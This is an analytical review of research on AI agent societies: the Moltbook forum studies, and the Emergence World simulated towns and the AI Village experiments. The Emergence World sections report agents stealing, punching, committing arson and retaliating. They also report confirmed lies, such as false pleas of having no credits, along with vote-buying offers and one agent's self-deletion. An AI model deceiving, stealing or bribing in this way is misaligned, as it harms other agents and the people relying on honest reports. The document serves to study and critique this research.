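The agents run on OpenClaw, the platform that OpenLife also used. An owner installs it, describes the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, and directs the agent to join Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that such files determine what the agent believes, how it writes and which topics it takes up. Some owners leave the agent a lot of latitude. Through its installation file, Moltbook also instructs the agent to fetch a checklist from its server every 30 minutes and carry it out by looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and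 colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026). The file also includes the line "be the friend who shows up". So the agents have no common goal, but they have a schedule and a standing instruction to take part, and some have owners who want to sell something.

Within days of its launch, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found the site's database unprotected and learned that about 17,000 people controlled all those accounts. Most of the accounts never wrote anything. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented by 6 October 2026, producing 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments.

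Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported the site's sale to Meta in March. According to DW, the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta's superintelligence laboratory, and Meta did not disclose the price. The number of active agents was already falling by then. It peaked at around 124,000 a week during the launch and later fell by more than a factor of ten. In early October the forum still received roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of agents a day were writing for the first time.

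### A steady average

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction within an AI-only society. They exclude changes caused by the agent's own drift or by outside events that affected all agents at once. They studied posts and comments on the Moltbook forum up to 8 February to see whether posts became more alike, whether individual agents adapted, and whether any leaders or shared points of reference lasted.

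Like the OpenLife researchers, they turned each text into a list of numbers, here a vector $v_p$ for each post $p$. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the posts are, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. If day $t$ has $N_t$ posts, in a set $P_t$, the daily centroid is their average:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{p \in P_t} v_p$$

Centroid similarity is the cosine between the centroids of two days, $S_{\text{centroid}}(t,u) = \cos(c_t, c_u)$. Pairwise similarity compares every post from one day with every post from the other, and then takes the average:

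$$S_{\text{pairwise}}(t,u) = \frac{1}{N_t N_u}\sum_{p \in P_t}\sum_{q \in P_u}\cos(v_p, v_q)$$

Suppose each post's vector has only two numbers. The first measures how much the post is about being an agent, and the second runs from philosophy (negative) to code (positive). On Monday, two agents write posts with the vectors $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. On Tuesday, two other agents write posts with the vectors $(0.28, 0.96)$ and $(0.28, -0.96)$. The centroids are $(0.6, 0)$ and $(0.28, 0)$, which point in the same direction, so the centroid similarity is 1. The four cosines between a Monday post and a Tuesday post are 0.936, −0.6, −0.6 and 0.936, so the pairwise similarity is only 0.168. The average subject is the same on both days, even though the posts have little in common. If all four posts had been $(1, 0)$, both measures would have been 1.

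On Moltbook, centroid similarity rose to nearly 1 within days and stayed there, while pairwise similarity remained low. Li and colleagues conclude that the forum's average content quickly stabilised without its agents all writing about the same things. Phrases kept appearing and disappearing at a steady rate, and clusters of similar posts stopped tightening after about three days. Unlike pairs of Claude copies in a closed conversation, the crowd did not converge on one theme.

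The diversity is a solid finding, but the stabilisation may be partly an effect of sample size. Imagine a crowd that never changes, in which two randomly chosen posts have an average similarity of $s$. With $N$ posts a day, and vectors of length 1, the centroid similarity between two days will be about

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

because the average of a few posts is noisy and the average of many isn't. If $s$ is 0.1, this gives 0.69 for 20 posts a day and 0.999 for 10,000. Moltbook's comment network had 19 agents on 28 January and 23,262 a week later, so centroid similarity would have shot up even if nothing about the agents had changed. Pairwise similarity has no such problem, since its expected value doesn't depend on the number of posts.

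### Agents that stay as they were

The definition of socialization concerns individual agents, so the tests on individuals matter more. Li and colleagues took every agent with at least ten posts, split its history in half, and compared the centroids of the two halves. Most agents had moved only a little, in unrelated directions, and were as likely to have moved away from the forum's overall centre as towards it.

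The researchers tested whether agents respond to feedback by taking each agent's posts ten at a time and picking out the highest-scoring 30% and the lowest-scoring 30%. If an agent learns from votes, its next ten posts should be more like the high-scoring posts and less like the low-scoring ones. The agents' posts shifted this way no more than they appeared to when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

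Commenting on another agent's post also had no apparent effect on what the commenter posted later. Relative to a baseline of random posts from the same day, the commenter's next 20 posts were no closer in content to that post than its previous 20. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence" and suggest that an agent's direction comes from its model or initial prompt.

This last test excludes most of the agents. To qualify, an agent needed 20 posts before a comment and 20 after it, all within twelve days of the launch, but the average agent wrote only about seven posts in the first month. Prolific accounts are also the most likely to be simple scripts, which can't adapt. There is also little reason to expect a lasting effect from one comment, since a person who replies to a post about bread doesn't usually write about bread for the next 20 posts. Without the same measurement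 on a human forum, it is hard to know how unusual the agents were.

The agents did not develop lasting leaders. The researchers mapped who commented on whom each day and calculated each agent's PageRank, which is high if the agent gets attention from others that also get attention. Fewer than ten agents stood out on any day, and which agents stood out changed from day to day.

To test for shared memory, researchers published 45 posts asking for the forum's most influential users, its notable posts, or general recommendations. Fifteen of these posts received comments, five received comments that named any user or post, and only one received valid references, which didn't agree with each other. The 30 posts without comments are weak evidence that the agents lack shared memory, because most posts on Moltbook get no comments whatever their content. The threads with invalid or inconsistent references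 are better evidence, but there are very few of them.

### Do upvotes change agents after all?

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It tracks 148,335 agents from the launch to the end of February and reports that they respond strongly to social rewards and enforce their communities' norms.

To test whether rewards encouraged agents, they calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its best-scored post, and took a share above 50% as a sign that success had encouraged the agent. The share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and about 35% near the middle of the karma ranking. Chance could explain the lower figure. If an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its $n$ posts, the average share after it is $(n-1)/2n$, which is 33% for an agent with three posts and always below 50%. Chance therefore can't explain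 the 60%, but timing might. If votes were easiest to get in the crowded first days, an agent's best-scored post would tend to be early, and most of its posts would come later whether or not the votes encouraged it.

Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with the descriptions in their public profiles. After their best-scored post, 71% of the 9,214 qualifying agents wrote posts less similar to their descriptions, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues attribute this drift to social reward. A rival explanation is a token scheme called mbc-20, in which agents minted tokens by posting short machine-readable orders. On 9 February the forum received 356,389 of these orders, 96% of all posts that day. An agent that posted about its interests in January and minted tokens in February would have drifted from its profile regardless of its votes. Li and colleagues'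 data end on 8 February, the day before this surge, and exclude posts repeated more than a thousand times, so the two studies cover rather different crowds.

Profiles are also a poor guide to an agent's instructions. Agents read the owner's SOUL.md file, which is separate from the profile. When the researchers compared each post with its author's profile, 5.8% of posts passed a similarity threshold that 5% of randomly matched posts and profiles would pass.

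The token flood also provided the evidence on norms. Minting posts appeared in 47 of 160 communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Agents in these communities wrote 886 distinct posts discussing the scheme, and 305 of them were complaints, such as that every other post was "mint spam". Some complaints came from communities that the scheme had never reached. The agents were reacting to other agents' behaviour, but it is less clear that they had learned a norm from their community, because a model that had just joined might well object to a feed full of machine code. The study does not test whether the complaints made any agents stop.

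The two papers therefore conflict much less than they appear to. An agent can post more after a success without writing more posts like the successful one, and it can complain about spam without moving towards the forum's average topic. Feng and colleagues also found that when a post was hostile to another agent, 13.7% of the comments below it were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. This is consistent with Li and colleagues, who looked for effects in later posts and found none. An agent reads the thread before it replies, so the hostility is in its context, but the thread may no longer be in its context when it writes later posts.

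The studies disagree about whether rewards change what agents write about. Here Li and colleagues have the stronger design because they compared the real scores with shuffled ones. Feng and colleagues would need a similar comparison to show that reward causes drift, for instance with equally active agents that never had a popular post, and with the minting orders removed.

### Threads without conversation

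Conversation among members could also be a sign of a society, even if nobody's opinions change. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days and found very little conversation. In 85.6% of threads with any comments, no comment received a reply, and in 91.4% the original author never came back. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. According to an automatic classifier, about two-thirds of comments did not support, dispute or rephrase the post they were under.

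Few agents stayed long enough to get to know one another. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that in the first twelve days, the median account's first and last visible actions were two and a half minutes apart. Of the agents that posted or commented at least five times in the first 40 days, 92.7% had stopped by the end.

Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of this to the checklist. They identified six changes in archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and looked at what agents did after each. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour at once. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, the daily number of posts halved. Because editing one file can change activity this much, the forum is more like a single program running on many machines than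 a community with its own habits.

Yet in aggregate the forum resembles human ones. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts attracted enormous numbers of comments while most attracted hardly any, much as on Reddit, though very large threads were somewhat rarer. As threads aged, they also lost momentum at about the rate earlier researchers had measured on Twitter.

Voting was the clearest exception. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, upvotes grew as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations for this, including downvotes and the author's standing. The checklist's lack of emphasis on voting could explain why upvotes were scarce, but not why they were relatively scarcer in large threads,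 because the exponent would still be 1 if agents were equally reluctant to upvote everywhere.

Threads can be flat even when their statistics resemble those of human discussions. Small threads are nearly always flat, because the median thread has only two commenters. Only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments were completely flat, but these larger discussions grew wider and hardly deeper, with a median depth of three.

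The human-like patterns are weak evidence of a society, because very simple processes produce them too. In June 2026, thousands of agents found that they could edit a small public wiki during a timed test, and used it to help one another. Each ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reproduced the uneven distribution of agents across the wiki's pages with a model that has one free parameter, in which agents copy whatever the environment shows them. A forum that shows popular posts to every visitor also gives agents many things to copy.

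### Who was posting?

All of this assumes that the agents posted without human direction. Moltbook did not verify this, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 agents over 61 days, acknowledges that it cannot distinguish autonomous agents from those that a person directs or impersonates. An early security hole let people post as any agent, and according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, one person used it to write a viral post.

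Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, set to intervals of four hours or more in the first fortnight, whereas people can intervene at any time. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Li interpreted a ratio below 0.5 (regular posting) as autonomy and a ratio above 1 (irregular posting) as human influence. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

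There are good reasons to doubt those percentages. An agent that wakes on a timer still decides each time whether to post. If it posts with probability $p$ at each waking, the measure comes out at $\sqrt{1-p}$. An agent that posts at one waking in ten scores 0.95 with no human involvement, and an agent has to post at more than three in four wakings to count as autonomous. Moltbook also went offline for 44 hours during the fortnight. An agent that otherwise posted every four hours without fail would score about 1.02 if that gap were included, just enough to put it in the human-influenced group. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead took irregular timing as a sign of scripts working in bursts. They found it in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still running, usually with only seconds or minutes between actions.

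Ning Li relies mainly on the outage to validate the method. Every agent needed new login details afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that people had rushed back. But an account that returned early probably had posts from before and after the outage, and the gap between them would make it look irregular. Scoring each account only on its posts from one side of the outage would remove the problem.

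The timing evidence about Moltbook's most famous episodes is also inconclusive. The press had reported agents claiming consciousness, writing manifestos against humanity and founding Crustafarianism, a religion about lobsters and moulting. Ning Li traced six such themes to their first posts and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the first posters could be classified. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. One of the other themes, agents' fond talk of "my human", echoed a suggestion in Moltbook's own instructions. A person may have started any of these episodes, so they can't count as evidence of a culture that agents invented, but the timing doesn't prove that people started them all.

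The lack of conversation is the finding least weakened by the objection. Four studies measured how often agents returned one another's comments and found rates from about 1% to 3.3%, far below the 20% or more usual among people. Owners steering their agents by hand would presumably answer those who replied to them, which would raise the rate. Spam scripts would lower it, and in the early data four spamming accounts produced 32% of all comments, nearly all on one day. But when De Marzo and colleagues excluded the threads flooded by spam, the remaining discussions were still shallow.

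The findings about individual agents are more likely to reflect the influence of scripts or human owners. A script that ignores feedback looks the same as a language model that ignores it, so some of the inertia may come from scripts. If an owner enjoyed a popular post and told the agent to write more, that would produce the same increase that Feng and colleagues attribute to the agent. Some of the complaints about minting may come from annoyed owners.

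Researchers can get around this problem by owning the agents. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, put thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each, and varied one part of the set-up at a time. When they changed only the personality file, SOUL.md, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words, for an "Oracle" told to speak rarely, to 261, for an "Explainer". When they changed only the model, it ranged from 92 to 216. An agent described as a contrarian used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent. The experiment shows that an owner's file can produce large differences between agents on the same model and forum, which fits the idea that agents' behavior depends mostly on how they were set up before they joined. It can't show how much personality files matter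 in general, because each condition had only one agent and the personalities were chosen to be as different as possible.

The same approach could show whether votes change what agents write. In a 2013 experiment on a site used by people, which Zerhoudi and colleagues cite, researchers gave out single upvotes at random and found that each made further upvotes 32% more likely. Someone could deploy a few hundred agents with known instructions, upvote a random half of their posts, and compare what they write next.

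## What happens in a simulated town where agents have roles but no common goal?

On Moltbook, researchers mostly had to guess what owners had told their agents. The builders of a simulated town write all the instructions themselves and decide what the agents can do and what they lose by doing it. This makes it easier to find out where a custom or a crime came from, if someone reads the instructions closely.

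### Two earlier towns

Smallville (2023), built by researchers from Stanford and Google, was a village of 25 agents running on ChatGPT. Each agent recorded what it observed, scored its memories by importance, and occasionally drew and stored broader conclusions from them. According to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), the agents made friends, went to the pub, and asked one another out when a researcher suggested a Valentine's Day party. The designers had also written each agent a short biography, but the agents chose their friends and dates themselves.

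In 2024, the start-up Altera's Project Sid put about a thousand agents into Minecraft, a building game. The agents split into occupations, set up markets and showed the beginnings of a religion, according to DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026). The religious belief came from the designers, who had made some of the agents priests of Pastafarianism, a parody faith. The agents then spread that belief.

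Both projects used models from a single vendor, so neither could separate the model's contribution from the town's.

### One town, five populations

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of one town for 15 days, keeping the same ten characters in each but varying the models they ran on. In four copies, all the agents ran on the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two on GPT-5-mini. Flora, for instance, was the resource strategist in every town.

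The town had more than 40 places and over 120 tools, many of which worked only in specific places. For example, an agent had to be at the library to do research and at the police station to file a complaint. The town used real weather and news from New York.

Each agent had three kinds of memory. The scaffold automatically logged events, actions and conversations, and the agent could search this log. The agent also kept a diary of periodic summaries and a list of its relationships that recorded alliances, conflicts and levels of trust.

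The agents could change the town by voting. A proposal passed if 70% of all agents supported it, and its proposer's support counted automatically, so in a full town it needed six more votes. A hidden administrative agent carried out passed proposals, which could amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or delete an agent.

The town as a whole had no goal, but each resident's role came with a "north star". Flora's was an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. Anchor, nominally the conflict mediator, was told to "manufacture productive conflict", and Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was told to take what it could. The prompt that all ten shared ended with the ultimate goal of living, exploring, thriving, excelling, evolving and finding fulfilment.

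### Staying alive

Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. To recharge, it had to spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency, and it started with three. It could earn more by presenting an achievement at the Victory Arch, where the agents periodically voted on who deserved a grant. Otherwise it had to ask another agent for credits or steal them.

Agents in this town die without credits, so they would have an incentive to survive even if the prompt didn't mention living. Masumori and Ikegami's foragers were in much the same position. Survival isn't a common goal, though, because one agent can live while another starves. The agents have mixed motives. They compete for credits, because a credit that one agent spends is no use to another, but they also need one another's votes to earn any.

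Agents could also gain from crime. A theft took everything the victim had, up to ten credits, which is more than three times an agent's starting balance. Agents also had to keep up a score called Influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating people among the ways to raise it, then added that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which a model playing a character might well take as a suggestion to use it.

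Akkil and colleagues write that every agent received explicit prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and Desmarais (2026), in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, repeats the list. The prompts reproduced in the paper are less emphatic. They ban violence and theft in remarks within the passages that introduce those options, and they ban arson in the tool's description. They contain no explicit ban on deception or hoarding, and the researchers class deception among acts that break no explicit rule when they define their measure of it. The constitution's five founding articles forbid none of the five acts. Agents that broke the rules were therefore ignoring a few passing remarks, but these were the same in every copy of the town, so they can't explain why the copies turned out differently.

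### What became of the five towns

The violation rates in the table come from Akkil and colleagues, except for the mixed town's overall rate, which is calculated here from their figures for its models. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Alive at the end | Violations per 100 actions | Crimes, company's total | Articles added to the constitution | Public posts |
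|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 249 |
| Gemini | 10 | 5.3 | 683 | 12 | 281 |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4 | 352 | 15 | 360 |
| Grok | 0 | 4.6 | 183 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The crime totals are less reliable than they look. The company reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The two figures may count different acts, since the project's code page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, lists intimidation as a crime, while the paper's definition covers only punches, thefts and arson. However, the breakdown seems to include at least one act of intimidation. The paper also gives Flora 28 arsons in one place and 56 in another. These discrepancies don't change the order of the towns.

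The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction, a rule that public research claims must be testable, and a reputation scheme. Their role descriptions show that they did not invent these institutions entirely on their own. Flora, who proposed the tax, had been instructed to push proposals on taxes and penalties so that the economy would punish inaction.

Over the whole run, the Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues count anything above 85% as rubber-stamping. But the voting rule may exaggerate the agreement. A proposal passed automatically with its sixth supporting vote. If voting then closed, the last three agents could not vote, and opponents who were slow to reach the town hall would not have been counted. The figures are consistent with this, since about 325 votes were in favour, enough to pass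 54 proposals at six votes each, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes.

In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back in the same minute. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day, and all ten were dead within four days. Because the violence began so early, it looks more like a default behaviour than drift. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers instead think the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct traits.

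Crime rate alone does not explain why the Grok agents died, since the Gemini agents committed violations at a slightly higher rate for 15 days and all survived. The Gemini agents also talked a lot and sustained elaborate shared stories that nothing in the town's records supported, which Akkil and colleagues call "shared hallucination".

The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes because they did almost nothing. They didn't vote on any of the open proposals, and all of them died within seven days. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, writes that they forgot to prioritise their own survival. Forgetting is unlikely, because at every turn the scaffold put the agent's energy level in the prompt, with a warning that the agent would die at zero. The agents had this information but didn't act on it, rather like the models that Everitt and colleagues found using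 only part of their abilities to pursue a goal.

The mixed town's agents voted, wrote and traded the most of any population, and three of them survived. Credits were extremely unequal among the survivors, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and can't exceed 0.67 for three people, so one survivor held about nine-tenths of the three agents' combined credits.

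Akkil and colleagues describe the five results as distinct attractor states, although all five towns had the same starting conditions. They ran each configuration several times and got broadly the same outcome, which shows that it is repeatable. To show that it is an attractor, they would have to vary the starting conditions, for example by starting a Claude town with a crime wave already under way.

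The labels also don't consistently follow the researchers' own definitions. The researchers define collapse as fewer than half of the starting agents still operating before the end. The GPT-5-mini and mixed towns both meet that definition, but the researchers label the first "dysfunction", a category that requires an intact population, and the second "complexity". The finding that the towns had visibly diverged within a week is less surprising given that two of the populations were extinct by then.

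### The town without crimes had the most confirmed lies

Agents punch and steal using specific tools, which leave a record, but there is no tool for lying. Akkil and colleagues therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five towns in batches of 50 and flag any that looked deceptive. They then checked each flag against the credit ledger, the votes and the logs.

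In the typical confirmed lie, an agent told several others in turn that it had no credits, was about to shut down and needed just one credit, although the ledger showed credits in its account.

| Town | Flags | Confirmed | Impossible to check | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18, plus 11 set aside | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
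| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 11 flags set aside came from experiments in which Claude agents spread false claims to see how the others would respond. The agents had declared that these were experiments.

The result is a good reason not to call the Claude town safe based on its crime figures, but it doesn't establish that Claude agents lied the most. The Claude town had ten living agents for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, so its agents told 0.12 confirmed lies each per day. The Grok agents had about 40 agent-days at most, so their four lies come to at least 0.1 per agent per day, about the same rate. The totals also count a single false plea sent to five neighbours as five lies, and the researchers estimate that the 29 Claude flags amount to about six episodes. If the mixed town's nine uncheckable flags were all real lies, its total would be 21, more than the Claude town's 18.

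The flagging model marked some true accusations as fabricated. For example, it flagged a Gemini agent's complaint that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, although the logs record both acts. Without the audit, violent towns would have looked more dishonest only because their residents had more to complain about.

Few corrupt offers led to confirmed deals. The Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two vote trades and no completed bribes. The recipient in one of those trades publicly repudiated and refunded it.

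One of the confirmed falsehoods is open to dispute. Agents in the mixed town voted to create a new resident, Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing a welcome for it, including an open letter. Akkil and colleagues count the invention of Lux as misinformation, but an agent that trusted the town hall's record might have mentioned Lux in good faith.

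The audit confirmed no lies by the mixed town's two Claude agents, whose four flagged statements were all truthful offers of credits for votes. Most of the town's confirmed lies came from Gemini agents, although the paper reports 12 lies in total and its breakdown by model adds up to 13. These findings also contradict a popular account, reported by Shaastra, that Claude agents "stayed honest" on their own and changed in mixed company. The ledger suggests something closer to the reverse, but with so few episodes, the Claude agents' better record in the mixed town may well be luck.

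### Two offenders and a reprisal

Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the mixed town, or 91%. Akkil and colleagues conclude that violations correlate with an agent's model and not its role. But the town's third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three, even though its instructions recommended physical confrontations. Flora committed 7.8 violations per 100 actions, Mira 3.1 and Anchor 0.6. Anchor took only about 500 actions to Mira's 3,300, so it may have died before it had much opportunity to commit violations.

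The researchers' best-known example is Kade, a Claude agent whose job was to take risks. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none.

Lovely and Kade also did more constructive work. On the twelfth day, Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 tool calls made by the town's agents, with four predictions and a probability for each. It cited four earlier papers written in the town, including one of Kade's. Lovely also built a brick monument to the dead agents. The instructions encouraged this work too, since the shared prompt called scientific exploration the town's richest calling and Lovely's role was to be the town's memory. But no instruction told the two agents to cite each other or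 build a monument.

Commentators paid the most attention to Mira's deletion. Mira and Flora had declared themselves a couple, and Mira later cast the deciding vote to delete itself. In its diary it called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". aigovernancelead, in *Emergence World*, sets the story in the Gemini town, and alphai.cz (2026) places the romance there. The deletion can't have happened in the Gemini run that the paper reports, because all ten of its agents were alive at the end and no town ever gained a new agent. It more likely happened in the mixed town, where Mira and Flora also ran on Gemini.

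### Did the agents pick up one another's norms?

Akkil and colleagues use "normative drift" to mean a change in how well an agent follows the rules when the agents around it behave differently. As evidence, they compare each model's violation rate in its own town with its rate in the mixed town.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
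| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Every model's rate moved towards the middle in the mixed town, as one would expect if agents adjust to their company. But Claude's rate started at zero and could only rise, and the change for GPT-5-mini comes from a handful of acts. The Gemini figure depends on whether Flora set 28 fires or 56. If the correct count is 56, Gemini's rate in the mixed town rises to about 4.7% and half of the difference disappears.

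The Claude figure is based entirely on Kade, who took 1,826 actions in the Claude town without a violation. Even if Kade's underlying violation rate were the same in both towns, all three violations would fall in the other town's longer record about a third of the time. That estimate treats the violations as independent, but they were all part of one quarrel, so the true chance is probably higher.

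Chance is only part of the difficulty, because nobody in the Claude town burned down Kade's house, and we don't know what Kade would have done there if someone had. Emergence AI's announcement suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. An agent that had learned to steal would presumably have kept stealing from whoever was convenient, but Kade stole only from the agent that had wronged it, and then stopped. Such retaliation still fits the broad definition of normative drift, but the difference between retaliation and a learned norm matters to anyone running these agents, because an agent that retaliates should settle down once the provocation ends.

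The Grok result is much harder to dismiss. The three Grok agents committed ten violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed town, where a violation rate of 4.6% would have produced about 105. If each action is an independent draw, chance almost certainly doesn't explain a gap that large.

The actions weren't independent, though, and the two groups of Grok agents differed in their roles and the length of their runs as well as their neighbours. The Grok town's 4.6% is an average over ten roles, including Flora and Anchor, who were heavily involved in the town's first fights. The mixed town's Grok agents were Genome, Anvil and Blackbox. The 4.6% also comes from four days in which everyone was dying, while the mixed town ran for 15 days. It would be fairer to compare the same three characters over the first four days in both towns.

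Retaliation could also account for a large drop without any change in norms. Suppose that each violation provokes $k$ further violations on average. One unprovoked punch then leads to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

violations. If $k$ is 0.9, the total is ten. If the agents around never hit back, $k$ is 0 and the total is one. An agent could start fights exactly as often in both towns and still be involved in a tenth as many violations in the quieter one. This wouldn't be the whole explanation, because Flora and Mira gave their neighbours plenty to retaliate for, unless they mostly left the Grok agents alone. The logs would show whom they attacked.

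Akkil and colleagues also describe the surrounding norm inconsistently. They attribute the drop in the Grok agents' violations to a "low-violation majority" around them, but when they praise the Claude pair's research, they say the same town had a "high-violation majority". Each description is partly right, because most residents rarely broke a rule while two broke rules constantly. But if the theory can use either description, it can explain a rise in violations as easily as a fall. The Grok agents' neighbours averaged about 1.6 violations per 100 actions. If agents imitate the average of what they see, the Grok agents' rate should have stopped falling there, not at 0.4. If they imitate what most of their neighbours do, Flora and Mira should have started breaking fewer rules too.

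Akkil told Shaastra that an agent in the town who receives a hug tends to hug others within the hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. This would be more direct evidence of influence than a comparison of averages, but the pattern could also arise without imitation, because hugs cluster at parties and punches at quarrels. In experiments on how cheating spreads between agents, researchers avoid this problem by planting the bad example themselves.

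A more serious problem is that each condition has only one reported run. Ten agents who share a town are not ten separate trials, because one early punch can affect how all of them behave. Akkil and colleagues accept this. They make no statistical claims about how the models rank, and they want their observations read as illustrations, not causal claims. But they also conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it, which is a causal claim.

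They acknowledge other limits. They never varied the number of agents, the mix of roles or the length of the run, and their counts of crimes and votes are imperfect measures of order and government. They also used cheaper models, so flagship models might behave differently. The choice of models was uneven across vendors, with Grok running in a version without step-by-step reasoning and Claude represented by Sonnet rather than the smaller Haiku. Each agent's prompt also named the model it ran on, which could have led a model to act according to its reputation.

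Outside commentators raise some of the same objections. aigovernancelead points to the engineered tools and incentives, the small population, the role of chance and the lack of an independent audit, while alphai.cz stresses how much depends on how the developers built the town. The prompts support these objections, since there would have been no arson without an arson tool. Akkil and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, recommending that software block forbidden actions outright. Their employer has a stake in the matter because, according to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), it was founded to build autonomous AI that people can trust.

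For a second season, the company planned to use stronger models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT-5.4. In September it announced results from seven towns that had run for 16 days. This time the researchers staged shocks, including phishing attacks and disinformation. 杨 reported in *AI模拟实验现失控行为* that in one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to kill one of the group. They also developed a language that human observers found hard to follow. Staged shocks are more useful to study than spontaneous quarrels because the researchers know exactly when each shock began and which agents were exposed to it. To learn what a shock caused, they would also need to run the same town without it.

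## How does the same group behave when its goal is taken away?

The five towns of Emergence World ran on different models under the same instructions. In the AI Village, AI Digest does roughly the opposite by keeping the agents' computers, memories and group chat the same and changing what it asks them to do. Since April 2025, the agents have had assigned goals, short holidays, and weeks in which each picks its own goal. When AI Digest takes a goal away, the agents change what they work on and sometimes whom they work with, but their working habits hardly change.

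### The set-up

Each agent has a Linux computer with internet access, Google and GitHub accounts, and access to the chat. It takes one action at a time, such as a click or a message. Every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember and then starts a fresh session (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). If the agent's memory grows too long, the agent condenses it. The memory carries over from one goal to the next.

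The organisers announce each goal in the chat, usually on a Monday, and add a reminder to the agents' system prompts. After that they typically send one to four steering messages a week. Viewers could also post in the chat at first, but the organisers closed it to them in summer 2025.

The village began with four agents running for two hours a day. It had grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day when the outside observer Kozobarich described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. By spring 2026 the organisers had split the chat into two rooms, #best for the most capable model from each leading developer and #rest for the others. A Claude model writes a summary of each period from the logs, and AI Digest publishes it.

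### Working to a goal

The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. In 38 days the agents raised $1,984 for Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium. AI Digest notes that they tended to write coordination documents when they could have been fundraising. People in the chat helped a good deal, and one agent, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised most of the money, according to Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

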